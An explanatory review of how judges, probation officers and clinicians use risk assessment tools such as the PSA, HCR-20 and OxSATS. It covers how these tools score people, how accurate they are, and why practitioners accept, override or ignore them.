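# How Professionals Use Risk Scores: Structured Tools, Human Judgement and Opaque Models

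## What a structured risk tool is and what it leaves to judgement

A structured risk tool is a fixed procedure for rating how likely a person is to cause or suffer harm. It uses a set list of facts about the case to either compute a rating or guide a professional to one. Judges use these tools when setting bail terms, probation officers when planning supervision, psychiatrists when considering a discharge, and child protection workers when deciding which reports to investigate. In each setting, the tool informs a decision that the professional still makes.

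Suppose a 30-year-old man arrested for theft appears at a bail hearing. He has one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence) and another charge pending, and he missed a court date last year. In a court without a tool, the judge reads the file, listens to the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, observes the man, and forms a view of whether he will return for trial and stay out of trouble until then. No rule settles whether the missed court date matters more than the earlier conviction. She might also consider his job and his manner, and another judge could weigh the same things quite differently.

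Now suppose the court uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for this kind of hearing. The judge has everything she had before, plus a report listing the man's results on nine facts and the scores calculated from them. A score is only a prediction. If local policy attaches an action to it, such as release with a monthly check-in, that action is a recommendation. The judge is the reviewer, the professional who sees the score or recommendation and decides. If she departs from either, she overrides it.

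### Three approaches to assessing risk

The judge in the first courtroom used unstructured judgement, in which the assessor picks the relevant facts, measures them and combines them by experience alone. The name is slightly unfair. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* points out that a clinician may well impose some structure, but it will vary between clinicians, and perhaps between two patients of the same clinician.

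An actuarial tool applies a fixed formula to a fixed list of items to produce a risk rating, much as an insurer prices a policy. Structured professional judgement sits between this approach and unaided judgement. The tool specifies which risk factors the professional must consider, and the professional decides the overall level of risk.

The argument over these approaches goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical rules. In all but one, the rules did about as well as the clinicians or better. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) describe what followed in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*. By 1981 the psychologist John Monahan had estimated from the five available studies that when clinicians predicted violence, they were right at most one time in three. US courts kept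 admitting such predictions, so researchers turned from arguing against them to improving them. In the 1990s this work produced both actuarial tools and structured professional judgement, and by 2010 there were more than 400 risk assessment tools.

### The Public Safety Assessment: adding up points

The PSA is an actuarial tool that predicts three outcomes for a person awaiting trial: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that supports courts in using the tool, lists every weight in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), so anyone can work out the score of the man arrested for theft.

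| Fact about the defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 23 or older | not used | 0 | not used |
| Current charge not violent | not used | not used | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No prior felony (serious offence) conviction | not used | 0 | not used |
| No prior violent conviction | not used | 0 | 0 |
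| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| No older missed hearing | 0 | not used | not used |
| No prior sentence to incarceration | not used | 0 | not used |
| Total points | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Result | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | no violence flag |

The weights are whole numbers for convenience. The developers appear to have estimated them by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and then rounded them, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts. The sum is simple enough to do on paper, but APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to do this in real cases because people make mistakes. It also requires the report to show all nine factor results next to the scores, so the judge can see where the points came from.

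Much of the tool's structure is in its definitions, which the assessor applies before adding up any points. The Arizona Judicial Branch's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) restricts the assessor to administrative records of adult history and bars anything the defendant reports in an interview. It also settles questions on which reasonable people might differ. Two violent convictions from a single court case count as two, and a missed hearing does not count if the person was in jail at the time. The assessor leaves out an out-of-state charge if she cannot establish whether it is still pending.

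The scores don't specify what the judge should do with the man. For that, a jurisdiction needs a grid like the one described in APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, in which local policymakers match each pair of scores to a level of supervision. In the Montana Judicial Branch's *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026), a 4 for failure to appear and a 4 for new arrest lead to Release Level 2 of 3, which means the basic conditions, court reminders, and a check-in with a case manager at least once a month. The grid also lists outcomes for Montana defendants whose cases closed between 2023 and 2025. Of those with his appearance score, 70% appeared in court, and of those with his arrest score, 62% were not arrested.

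The same man can get different recommendations in different places even though his scores stay the same. The City of New Orleans matrix puts him at Risk Level 4 of 5. In California, the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department puts him at Level 1, the lowest. The levels carry different conditions in different places, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap shows how much of a "tool's recommendation" is a local committee's view of how a given risk should be handled.

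The nine factors also leave out things that judges would consider. A 40-year-old man with a clean record who is charged with murder scores 1 on both scales, the best possible result, and the violent charge adds only 2 of the 4 points needed for a violence flag. For such cases, APPR advises courts to write extra guidance for serious charges into the matrix. Under the guide, judges should also weigh what the lawyers, victims and witnesses say, along with the defendant's work, family and housing. Jurisdictions should keep the listed exceptions few so that they don't become the norm.

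### The HCR-20: a list without a total

Forensic psychiatrists and psychologists use the HCR-20 Version 3, a tool for structured professional judgement, to assess the risk of violence by people with mental disorders. HCR stands for historical, clinical and risk management, and *Risk factors for violence among female forensic inpatients with schizophrenia* lists the tool's 20 factors. The ten historical factors include earlier violence, substance use, employment, relationships and traumatic experiences. The five clinical factors cover the last six months and include insight into the illness, violent thoughts and instability. The five risk management factors cover the next six months and include where the patient will live and who will support them.

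The professional first gathers information and judges which of the factors are present. She then judges how relevant each factor is to this patient, a step the PSA doesn't have. Heavy drinking, for example, may have preceded every assault one man committed but had nothing to do with another man's. She uses the relevant factors to build what practitioners call a formulation, an account of why this person might become violent and in what circumstances. She then draws up a plan to manage the risk and gives a summary rating, usually low, moderate or high.

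She never adds up the factors. Palo Alto University notes in *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* that tools of this kind set no cut-offs and no formula for the level of risk. She can therefore rate a patient with four factors as a higher risk than a patient with twelve, if the four are the ones that have led to violence before.

Critics object to this freedom. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes a gap between weighing the individual factors and arriving at the formulation, and reports the complaint that professionals bridge it by combining the factors informally, which is roughly what unstructured judgement was criticised for. For the German version, *Risk factors for violence among female forensic inpatients with schizophrenia* cites median agreement between raters of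 0.65, with a range from 0.41 to 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. It calls this good to excellent, which seems generous for the bottom of the range.

### OxSATS: a percentage from a fitted model

The Oxford Suicide Assessment Tool for Self-harm (OxSATS) instead helps clinicians decide what care to offer someone who has come to hospital after harming themselves. Fazel, Vazquez-Montes and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare*, built and tested it on Swedish national register data for 53,172 people aged ten or over. They fitted the model on 37,523 of them, of whom 391 died by suicide within a year, and tested it on the other 15,649, of whom 178 did. The two groups came from different regions of Sweden, which made the test harder than a purely random split would have, because randomly split groups would have been more alike.

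The model has 11 predictors. Fazel and colleagues report a hazard ratio for each, which is the factor by which it multiplies the rate of suicide when everything else stays equal. Self-harm by hanging, strangulation or suffocation has the highest ratio, at 2.64. Psychotropic medication (drugs for mental illness) in the past three months has a ratio of 2.14, an overnight admission 1.76, and a psychiatric disorder in the past year 1.66. Being female halves the rate. The ratios multiply, so a patient with both recent medication and an overnight stay has about 3.8 times the rate of an otherwise identical patient with neither. Alcohol use disorder had no detectable effect, with a ratio of 0.97, but the team kept it in the model because they had decided to do so beforehand, based on earlier research.

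A clinician enters the 11 items into an online calculator and gets the probability of death by suicide within six and twelve months. These probabilities are mostly low, with a median twelve-month risk of 0.8% in the group used to build the model.

Someone has to pick a cut-off to turn a percentage into "higher risk" or "lower risk". For OxSATS, Fazel and colleagues had planned to use 5%, but most patients fell below it, and they came to prefer 1%. At that level, the tool flagged 82% of the people in the test group who died by suicide within a year, and left unflagged 54% of those who did not. Because suicide is rare, this still produces many false alarms. In the test group of 15,649 people, those rates work out at roughly 7,300 flagged patients, of whom about 146, or one in fifty, died by suicide. Fazel and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians look at the probability itself, and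 warn against letting a category settle who gets admitted. They present the tool as a complement to clinical judgement, and add that a prediction helps only if it leads to effective treatment.

### What it means for a tool to reduce discretion

A decision about risk involves four choices: which facts to consider, how to weigh them, what final rating to give, and what to do about the risk. The three tools differ in which of these choices they determine.

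| Choice | PSA | HCR-20 Version 3 | OxSATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to consider | Tool: nine factors from records | Tool: 20 factors | Tool: 11 predictors |
| How to weigh it | Tool: published points | Professional | Tool: fitted model |
| Final rating | Tool: two scores and a flag | Professional | Tool: a percentage |
| Action | Local matrix recommends, judge decides | Professional | Clinician |

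The table suggests that an actuarial tool removes a professional's discretion, meaning her room to choose among decisions without breaking a rule, only over the *rating*. This is narrower than the common claim that risk tools reduce discretion. A judge cannot decide that a missed hearing is worth one point, or that this defendant's pending charge should not count. The score does not formally limit her discretion over the *action*. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* says that scores should never by themselves justify holding someone in jail before trial. The Montana Judicial Branch asks for conditions consistent with its matrix, but lets the judge deviate because of the circumstances of the defendant or the case. The HCR-20 removes the least discretion, since it requires the professional to look at 20 things but leaves the weighing and the rating to her.

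A recommendation is closer to the reviewer's own decision than a score is, and it comes from a policy document rather than from the formula. A scoring manual can't show whether judges feel free to depart from the recommendation, which has to be studied in the courts.

### How accurate the tools are

The share of predictions that come true is a poor measure of a risk tool. If 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts "will not reoffend" for everybody is right 95% of the time but useless. Researchers therefore mostly report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. OxSATS, a suicide risk tool, reached 0.77 on the closely related c-index, so in about 77% of pairs of one person who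 died by suicide and one who did not, it gave the higher risk to the person who died.

AUC can be calculated without choosing a cut-off, but it measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. If every percentage that OxSATS produces were halved, its AUC would stay the same, even though the predictions would be much too low. AUC does not measure calibration, which means that about 10% of the people assigned a 10% risk should have the outcome. OxSATS was reasonably well calibrated, with 0.92 observed suicides for every one it predicted over twelve months, though it overpredicted somewhat more over six months (0.84).

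When a tool prints a score instead of a percentage, its calibration depends on the jurisdiction. The Calaveras sample matrix gives defendants with an appearance score of 5 a 69% likelihood of appearing in court. In Montana's recent cases, the rate for the same score was 53%. A judge who learned what a 5 means from the Calaveras matrix would be much too optimistic in Montana, even if the tool ranked defendants equally well in both places. APPR tells new jurisdictions that they will not know their own rates until they have used the tool for a while and analysed the results.

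Dyevre and Shahvaroughi bring together the main reviews of how well the tools predict. Across six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine instruments used in sentencing, they ranged from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people the range narrowed to between 0.57 and 0.75, so small samples probably explain some of the extremes. An older meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, found averages of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. These tools rank people clearly better than chance but far from reliably. Very few of the studies report calibration, even though a judge who reads "62% likely to stay arrest-free" is relying on it.

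Most people in the field would say that structured tools assess risk better than unaided professionals do, but the decades of research they would cite have serious weaknesses. Viljoen and colleagues conducted an umbrella review, a review of reviews, and found nine systematic reviews that compared structured with unstructured assessments of violent, sexual or general offending. All nine favoured structured assessments, but none compared tools and unstructured judgements directly. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws that created a high risk of bias. Many did not measure anyone's judgement of risk. They treated an administrative decision, such as whether to release a patient, as a prediction, even though a board may release a patient it thinks dangerous because the law requires it.

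Experiments with lay people have given mixed results. In 2018 Dressel and Farid gave online participants short descriptions of real defendants, and their predictions were about as accurate as those of COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts. But the participants learned after each case whether they had been right, which practising clinicians seldom do. When Lin and colleagues withheld that feedback in 2020, the tools predicted more accurately than the participants.

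Viljoen's group then made the direct comparison that had been missing. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025) pools 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgements and finds that the total scores of risk tools predicted both violent offending and any offending significantly better than unstructured judgement did. This is much stronger evidence than the older reviews offered for the usual belief that tools predict better, but it doesn't establish whether the advantage is large enough to matter in a particular court or clinic.

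The main meta-analyses, summarised by Palo Alto University, found little difference in accuracy between actuarial tools and structured professional judgement. Guy (2008), with 113 studies, found that structured professional judgement predicted about as well as actuarial instruments, particularly when researchers tested the professional's own summary rating. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2011) also found the two roughly equal in 68 studies of 25,980 people. In 2012 the same three researchers, with Doll, analysed 73 samples and again found that the type of tool made no significant difference. Their two datasets are similar and probably overlap a good deal, so the results should not count as two separate confirmations. In the 2012 analysis, 41% of the people whom violence tools classed as high risk went on to offend violently, while 91% of those classed as low risk did not.

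There are two reasons for caution about the finding that the two kinds of tool are equally accurate. Chevalier (2017), in *The Association between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk Ratings*, observes that studies often leave out the professional's summary rating. Researchers add up the item scores instead, which the HCR-20 does not require professionals to do, so they are testing an actuarial tool that nobody uses in the field. Singh, Grann and Fazel also reported in 2013 that, for both kinds of tool, studies by a tool's own designers found predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did. Current evidence suggests that the professional's summary rating does not reduce accuracy on average, but there is less evidence that it improves accuracy.

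### Recorded facts, private information and noise

The reason to expect that it might add something is that the professional knows more than the formula does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put this in a notation that makes the later evidence easier to follow. Let *Y* be what actually happens, for instance whether the defendant comes back to court. Let *X* stand for the recorded facts, *U* for private information, meaning relevant facts that the reviewer can see and the tool cannot, and *e* for noise, meaning things that sway the reviewer without telling her much about *Y*. Then

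- the tool's prediction is *f*(*X*),
- the reviewer's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *e*),

where *f* and *g* are the ways in which the formula and the human turn information into a prediction.

For the man arrested for theft, *X* is his age and his record. *U* might be that he has just started a job he is anxious to keep, which the PSA's rules exclude even if he mentions it, and *e* might be that his case is the last of a long afternoon. In OxSATS, a patient's hopelessness falls under *U* because the registers do not record it, though Fazel and colleagues say it is associated with suicide. The HCR-20 fits the scheme less neatly because the professional's judgement is part of the tool, so its rating already depends on *X*, *U* and *e*. Its list of 20 factors is meant to reduce *e* without losing *U*.

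A reviewer who overrides an actuarial score may be adding private information (*U*) or noise (*e*), and the two can feel identical to her. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse as an example of private information and demeanour as an example of noise, but a defendant's tears in court could be either. Only the outcomes of many cases can show which the reviewer added. Even those outcomes cannot show whether every override was justified, because the judge's decision, which they call *D*, also serves aims such as deterrence and retribution, so she can accept the tool's prediction entirely and still have a reason to decide otherwise.

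## Why practitioners accept risk tools, and how far they use them

Many practitioners complete risk tools because their employer requires it. Probation officers in England and Wales work under the *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020*, which His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service last revised in March 2026. They must record their assessments in OASys, a structured tool covering offending, living circumstances and attitudes, and they cannot set or change anyone's risk level without a formal assessment. They start from the Combined Serious Reoffending Predictor (CSRP), an actuarial estimate of the chance that a person will commit a seriously harmful offence within two years and receive a criminal sanction for it. They then consider what the formula may have missed and how soon harm could occur, and assign one of four risk levels.

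Under a rule like this, a completed form is weak evidence that the officer thinks the tool is any good. So researchers have had to ask practitioners directly, and practitioners have given several reasons for welcoming a tool but have also expressed considerable unease.

### What practitioners value in a tool

Practitioners like risk tools partly because a list of factors makes it harder to forget one. Ouaret Sorr and Ryland (2026), in *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, interviewed 15 doctors and nurses in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) about OxSATS, the suicide risk calculator. The clinicians valued it as a prompt, particularly when they were short of time or the case was complicated. A mental health social worker interviewed for *In defence of actuarialism*, a study of practitioners in northern England, similarly said that the decisions matter too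 much for staff to "miss things or just make assumptions".

A prompt can also change what a professional asks. Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, interviewed staff at three US health systems about a model that identifies patients at high risk of attempting suicide. One case manager had avoided asking some patients directly about suicidal thoughts for fear of making them uncomfortable, but the new procedure required it. Most patients didn't mind the question, and some of their answers surprised the case manager.

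Tools can give people in different services a common way to talk about risk. The 15 clinicians interviewed about OxSATS thought a percentage could help specialties communicate with each other, and senior staff with junior staff. Words are less dependable, because on HMPPS's scales "high" starts at 3% for serious reoffending and at 60% for violent reoffending of any kind. Two officers who both say "high risk" may therefore mean chances that differ twentyfold. Percentages avoid that confusion, but the clinicians did not agree on how high one should be before it prompts action.

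Ten of the 15 also liked how quick and simple OxSATS was, with its yes-or-no items and facts that they usually had to hand. Those in emergency departments thought it might help them decide whom to refer first for a mental health review. They have reason to want such help, since Ouaret Sorr and Ryland cite a study of three English centres in which up to 30% of patients who had harmed themselves received no psychosocial assessment. But following up a score can take time. At Kaiser Permanente Washington, one of the health systems in the US study, a clinician who saw a suicide flag had to fit a structured questionnaire into an appointment that the patient might need for something else, then document the answers and arrange any further care.

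The case for consistency is clearest when practitioners assess the same person differently. In *A Risky Business*, Thornton gave invented cases to focus groups of probation officers in six locations. The officers differed in how they assessed risk and what they concluded, partly because of local practice and the influence of middle managers. Thornton calls the result "justice by geography". A probation officer in *In defence of actuarialism* said that colleagues' views of an offender varied with how well they got on with him.

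A formula removes this variation only after someone has entered the facts. Some clinicians who tried OxSATS were unsure what counted as an "overnight admission" or a "drug use disorder", so two of them could enter different answers for the same patient and get different percentages. The PSA manual includes long definitions to prevent this.

### The OxSATS interviews

Ouaret Sorr and Ryland's study is the first to ask clinicians for their views on OxSATS, and it shows that professionals can speak warmly of a tool they do not use. The interviews took place between January 2025 and February 2026 and lasted about an hour each. Eight of the clinicians worked in Oxford, five in London and two elsewhere in the UK. They came from emergency and acute medicine, liaison psychiatry (mental health care inside general hospitals), old age psychiatry and community nursing. Thirteen had worked in mental health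 services for at least six years.

Each clinician applied the calculator to two invented patients, one with a higher risk profile, and rated how well its estimates matched their own judgement, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The mean rating was 3.82 for the higher-risk patient, from 11 clinicians, and 3.75 for the other, from 12. The three pilot interviews did not include the rating, and one later participant did not rate the higher-risk patient.

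Ouaret Sorr and Ryland call this good alignment, which fairly describes the averages, but individual reactions were more mixed. Over half the clinicians questioned the percentage for the higher-risk patient because it seemed too low, and both specialists in older adults were more worried about the patient with the lower OxSATS score. The patients were invented and had no outcomes to check, so a rating of 5 shows only that the clinician agreed with the formula, not that either was right.

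All 15 clinicians wanted to use OxSATS only alongside their ordinary assessment. Ten worried that structured tools could detract from clinical reasoning and put the clinician's convenience ahead of the patient. Nine objected that OxSATS leaves out private information they would want to know, such as suicidal thoughts, recent life events and whether the patient has anyone to turn to. Several added that the conversation is itself part of the treatment, because it helps patients feel heard, and that working through a checklist could spoil it.

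The clinicians also said that if a score surprised them, they would go with their own judgement, and that they would treat an unexpectedly high percentage as a reason to look again. Ouaret Sorr and Ryland conclude that clinicians already recognise and actively manage the risks of relying on a tool. That seems too generous, because none of the 15 routinely used any tool that produces a risk score. They were predicting in an interview how they would act with imaginary patients. Six volunteered that they would be willing to try OxSATS after more validation, which is encouraging for its developers but doesn't show that they would use it.

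The participants may also have been more favourable to the tool than other clinicians. Ouaret Sorr and Ryland are both in Oxford's psychiatry department, and Ryland has written with Seena Fazel, who led the work on OxSATS, about how to test whether clinicians accept such tools. However, Ouaret Sorr and Ryland recruited participants without naming the tool, which should have reduced the chance that only enthusiasts signed up.

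Ouaret Sorr and Ryland report, however, that NHS England advises against structured suicide risk prediction tools in all mental health settings. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines, objects that labels such as "low risk" give a false sense of certainty. Eleven of the 15 clinicians also disliked such labels and preferred percentages.

Supporters of OxSATS reply that the consensus against prediction tools rests largely on older instruments built with weaker methods. This reply has some merit, since few of the older tools produced a calibrated probability. But because suicide is rare, most of the patients OxSATS flags are still false positives. Someone could accept all of the tool's accuracy figures and still oppose using it to sort patients by predicted risk.

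Guidance has not settled what happens on the wards either. A survey of all 85 NHS mental health organisations, published in 2020 and cited by Ouaret Sorr and Ryland, found widespread use of risk tools, and 94% of the tools produced scores that informed how staff managed patients. The survey is older than NHS England's current guidance, so it cannot show whether staff are now ignoring that guidance. Still, its findings contrast sharply with the 15 clinicians who did not routinely use a scoring tool. Senior clinicians in the interviews thought their junior colleagues would want a formal guideline behind them before using a tool like OxSATS, which is a concern about how a decision will look later.

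### Defensible and defensive decisions

A social worker in *In defence of actuarialism* said that decisions need to be "accurate and backed up". The need to back up a decision is a reason to accept a tool, separate from the tool's accuracy, and people who write about probation discuss it in terms of defensible decisions. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Multi-agency public protection arrangements* defines a defensible decision as one that will withstand "hindsight scrutiny" if the person under supervision goes on to commit a serious offence or nearly does so.

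Hazel Kemshall, a criminologist whose work informs much of the official guidance, says in *Bias and error in risk assessment and management* (2021) that such a decision should rest on robust evidence, and on assessment tools and management techniques that current research supports. She advises practitioners to write down their first impression and the evidence for it, look deliberately for evidence against it, and consult colleagues. They should also ask whether responsible members of their profession would recognise the values behind their choice as reasonable. HMPPS requires officers to record their reasons, and asks them to explain why they gave the opposing evidence less weight.

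This standard concerns how someone reached a decision, because equally sound decisions can have different outcomes. Suppose an officer supervises 100 people over time, each with a CSRP score of 2%, which falls in the medium band. If the score is well calibrated, about two of them will receive a sanction for a seriously harmful offence within two years, but she cannot tell in advance which ones. If she treats all 100 as medium risk for the same good reasons, an inquiry that judged her by outcomes would count about two of these identical decisions as failures and the rest as successes. *The quality of public protection work in probation* (2025) sets a fairer expectation, that professionals cannot eliminate all risk but the public can expect them to be thorough and to take "all reasonable action".

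A professional makes a defensive decision to protect herself. Kemshall connects "defensive, back-covering practice" with the habit of dwelling on a vivid and terrible outcome without working out how likely it is. The same action can be defensible or defensive, depending on the professional's reasons. An officer might return a man to prison because he has started seeking out a former victim, and record why that matters given his earlier offences. Another officer might do it with no new evidence because she fears bad publicity.

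In practice, officers' motives for using risk tools are hard to separate. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Professor Hazel Kemshall* records her advice to practitioners: "You owe it to yourself to make the most defensible decision you can". The advice is sound, but it also appeals to the officer's own interest. A validated score in the file helps a careful officer explain her reasoning as much as it helps a frightened one protect herself from blame.

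There is plenty of evidence that practitioners are afraid of making mistakes. Thornton found that this fear affected officers' assessments, and describes them consciously making defensive decisions. In *Decision making under uncertainty in child protection*, Munro argues that when organisations punish mistakes, workers hide them and deal defensively with children and families.

### Does the tool cause the caution?

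*In defence of actuarialism* finds that practitioners are over-cautious, but traces this to fear of blame rather than to actuarial tools. Critics of risk assessment in social work have often blamed the tools, arguing that a number is hard to disregard and that thinking in numbers leads the profession to see its clients as collections of risk factors. The paper draws on interviews with 29 practitioners in forensic social work, mental health social work and probation, from fieldwork that ended in 2011.

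The practitioners feared leaving someone in the community who then hurt somebody, because everyone would find out. If they detained someone who would have done no harm, nobody could ever show it. A forensic social worker said, "You can't know, so it's pretty academic really." Others spoke of reporters on the doorstep and managers who would not protect them. A probation officer described inquiries that go through the records after a serious incident, when small omissions that people make every day look bad. Some took comfort in following policy, reasoning that mistakes will happen anyway but that having followed it would protect them.

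The best evidence for the paper's argument is that some practitioners were more cautious than their tools. One probation officer supervised a man with a low score on OGRS, an actuarial tool for predicting reconviction. The man didn't meet the criteria for high risk, but the officer had a worrying feeling about him and raised him to high risk anyway. He was eventually recalled to prison. A mental health social worker said something similar about people "you just know are risky", whatever the tool might indicate. These practitioners would have been less restrictive if they had followed the score. Such cases make it harder to argue that a return to personal judgement would make social work less risk-averse.

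But the same interviews suggest that the score adds some pressure of its own. Another probation officer described how hard it is to argue that someone with a 70% likelihood of reoffending will be all right, because if he isn't, the question will be "why did you over rule the score?" A colleague warned that an officer who lowers a risk rating is "taking a risk doing it". If these attitudes are common, anxious officers will be more willing to go above a low score than below a high one, so overrides will mostly raise the risk rating, even if the scores themselves are accurate. This is an inference from a few remarks. The study doesn't report how many of the 29 interviewees had raised or lowered a rating, and its fieldwork is now 15 years old.

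Until January 2026, HMPPS guidance told staff not to "inflate risk because of anxiety and access to resources", which suggests HMPPS knew that some did. The document's list of changes records the line's removal but gives no reason. The current version warns that overriding actuarial scores in domestic abuse cases usually makes predictions of reoffending less accurate, because practitioners weigh the same information differently.

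A score does not fully protect an officer who simply follows it. HM Inspectorate of Probation notes that a 2020 review of how agencies managed terrorist offenders criticised over-reliance on OASys assessments. The Probation Board for Northern Ireland's *Significant Risk of Serious Harm (SROSH) Procedures Revised 2026* (2026) likewise advises against relying too much on assessment tools. An officer therefore has to use the tool and be able to show that she thought for herself.

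### When the score itself feels like a liability

The clinicians whom Yarborough and colleagues interviewed had a different worry, that a score could get them sued. The researchers interviewed 30 clinicians and 10 administrators between May and November 2020. The participants' health systems were considering or piloting a model that uses electronic health records to predict a suicide attempt within 90 days of an outpatient visit.

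The two pilots presented the model's output to staff differently. HealthPartners, based in Minnesota, gave its case managers a weekly list of people in the top 2.5% of predicted risk and expected them to call everyone on it. Kaiser Permanente Washington flagged any patient above the 95th percentile in the clinician's schedule. The third system, Kaiser Permanente Northwest, had not adopted the model, so its staff described what they expected.

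Sixty per cent of interviewees had a favourable first impression of the idea, and 73% thought health systems had a responsibility to monitor suicide risk using their records. But clinicians worried about being sued for not responding to the model, or not responding fast enough. They saw a warning from the model as different from the same concern in a patient's notes or on a questionnaire. One imagined being off sick for a few days while a patient showed up as high risk, and coming back to find that the patient had died. Another thought that being the only person with access to the score would be a "major liability", and that sharing it with a care team would spread the responsibility.

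This is compatible with the probation officers' belief that a tool protects them from blame, because a documented score helps to justify a decision that agrees with it and counts against a professional who decides otherwise or does nothing. Timing and workload also matter. An officer completing OASys produces her assessment and her explanation together, whereas a clinician may receive a flag about a patient who doesn't answer the phone, on a day when she has no time to act on it. The clinicians wanted written procedures for such situations and clear limits to their personal responsibility.

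The health systems also did not show clinicians which predictors had produced a patient's score, a difficulty that users of the PSA do not have. A clinician who disagreed with a flag therefore could not explain what the model had got wrong. Interviews cannot establish whether a court would hold her liable, but her beliefs about liability may matter as much for acceptance as the law does.

### Completing a tool and acting on it

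Professionals can approve of a tool, fill it in correctly and still make the same decisions they would have made without it. Others may not use the tool at all. Clinicians at Kaiser Permanente Washington had to switch on the risk flag by hand before it would appear, and some of those interviewed had never done so. Training there consisted largely of team briefings and an information card, and a few clinicians did not remember any training.

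At HealthPartners, the case managers did use their list, but they grew tired of it. The list came out weekly, and the same names kept appearing because many risk factors, such as a past suicide attempt, never change. Some of these patients were already getting all the help available. Managers eventually let staff decide whether to repeat the questionnaire with someone who had recently completed it. That was sensible, but it meant that patients flagged in the same way could now get different responses.

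The mental health social workers in *In defence of actuarialism* had a tool that was supposed to determine a person's risk status. They completed the scoring and then made up their own minds. "There's a policy, but its not, you know, the law," one explained. Their agency said it used an actuarial approach, and someone who checked only whether the forms were complete would not have seen that the workers were deciding for themselves.

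Clinicians can like a risk tool without acting on it. In *Evaluating the Risk of Suicide and Violence in Severe Mental Illness* (Beaudry, Canal-Rivero and colleagues, 2022), 38 clinicians in Spain and China tried two Oxford calculators, OxMIS for suicide and OxMIV for violence, on 147 patients with schizophrenia-type illnesses or bipolar disorder. They found both easy to use. They reported that the violence score was similar to their own judgement in 68 of 72 questionnaires (94%), but that it had affected their practice in only 30 (42%). The Spanish clinicians filled in one questionnaire each and the Chinese clinicians one per patient, so the 72 questionnaires came from fewer than 72 people.

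The high agreement with OxMIV is less impressive than it looks because the tool put 138 of the 147 patients in the low-risk category. A clinician who assumed that nobody would be violent would have agreed with it nearly every time. A score that only confirms what the clinician already thought also gives her no reason to change the plan. Clinicians disagreed more often with the suicide tool, calling its score accurate in only half of the questionnaires. A tool might improve a decision or make it worse when it disagrees with the clinician, but this study did not follow patients to find out which.

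Larger surveys find similar behaviour among staff who have to use a tool every day. Miller and Maloney (2013), in *Practitioner Compliance With Risk/Needs Assessment Tools*, surveyed probation and parole staff across the United States. Staff generally completed the tools their agencies required, but some did so carelessly, some adjusted entries to get the result they wanted, and some ignored the result when they made decisions. Adjusted entries are the hardest of these for a manager to detect, because an override appears in the file, whereas an officer who changes an answer until the score suits her seems to agree with the tool.

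Judges are freer than probation staff to ignore a tool openly. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a risk assessment instrument the state had introduced for sentencing. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it useless or a waste of time. Pruss attributes this mainly to how the courts were organised, rather than to distrust of algorithms. Counties had different practices for ordering the background reports that judges read before sentencing, the state's sentencing commission had altered the instrument after years of opposition, and judges did not reliably receive information about it.

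Even faithful use of a tool does not guarantee better results. Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson (2018), in *Do Risk Assessment Tools Help Manage and Reduce Risk of Violence and Reoffending?*, reviewed 73 studies of what happened after professionals used a tool. Professionals did not consistently follow the tools or use them to guide their plans. They matched the intensity of supervision or treatment to a person's level of risk moderately well, but often did not address the specific problems the assessment had identified, such as drug use. The evidence on whether violence and reoffending fell was mixed, and too weak to show that tools reduce either. Beaudry and colleagues cite a randomised trial of START, a tool for structured professional judgement in mental health services, which also suggested no improvement in outcomes.

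Yarborough and colleagues describe a more hopeful result from the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to former members of the US armed forces. A programme there used a prediction model to find the 0.1% of patients at highest risk of suicide, and was associated with more outpatient visits, more written safety plans and fewer documented suicide attempts. This association does not prove that the programme caused the improvement. The programme also combined prediction with extra care, so the model may account for only part of any benefit. Similarly, the 2018 review found that tools appeared to help more where agencies introduced them carefully, trained their staff and told staff what to do about each level of risk.

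## How a recommendation changes who is blamed

When an agency tells its staff what to do about each level of risk, it adds a recommendation to the score. The recommendation contains no new facts about the person. Economists have proposed that it may still influence a professional who already knows the score, because if she follows it and the case goes badly, she shares the blame with whoever wrote it.

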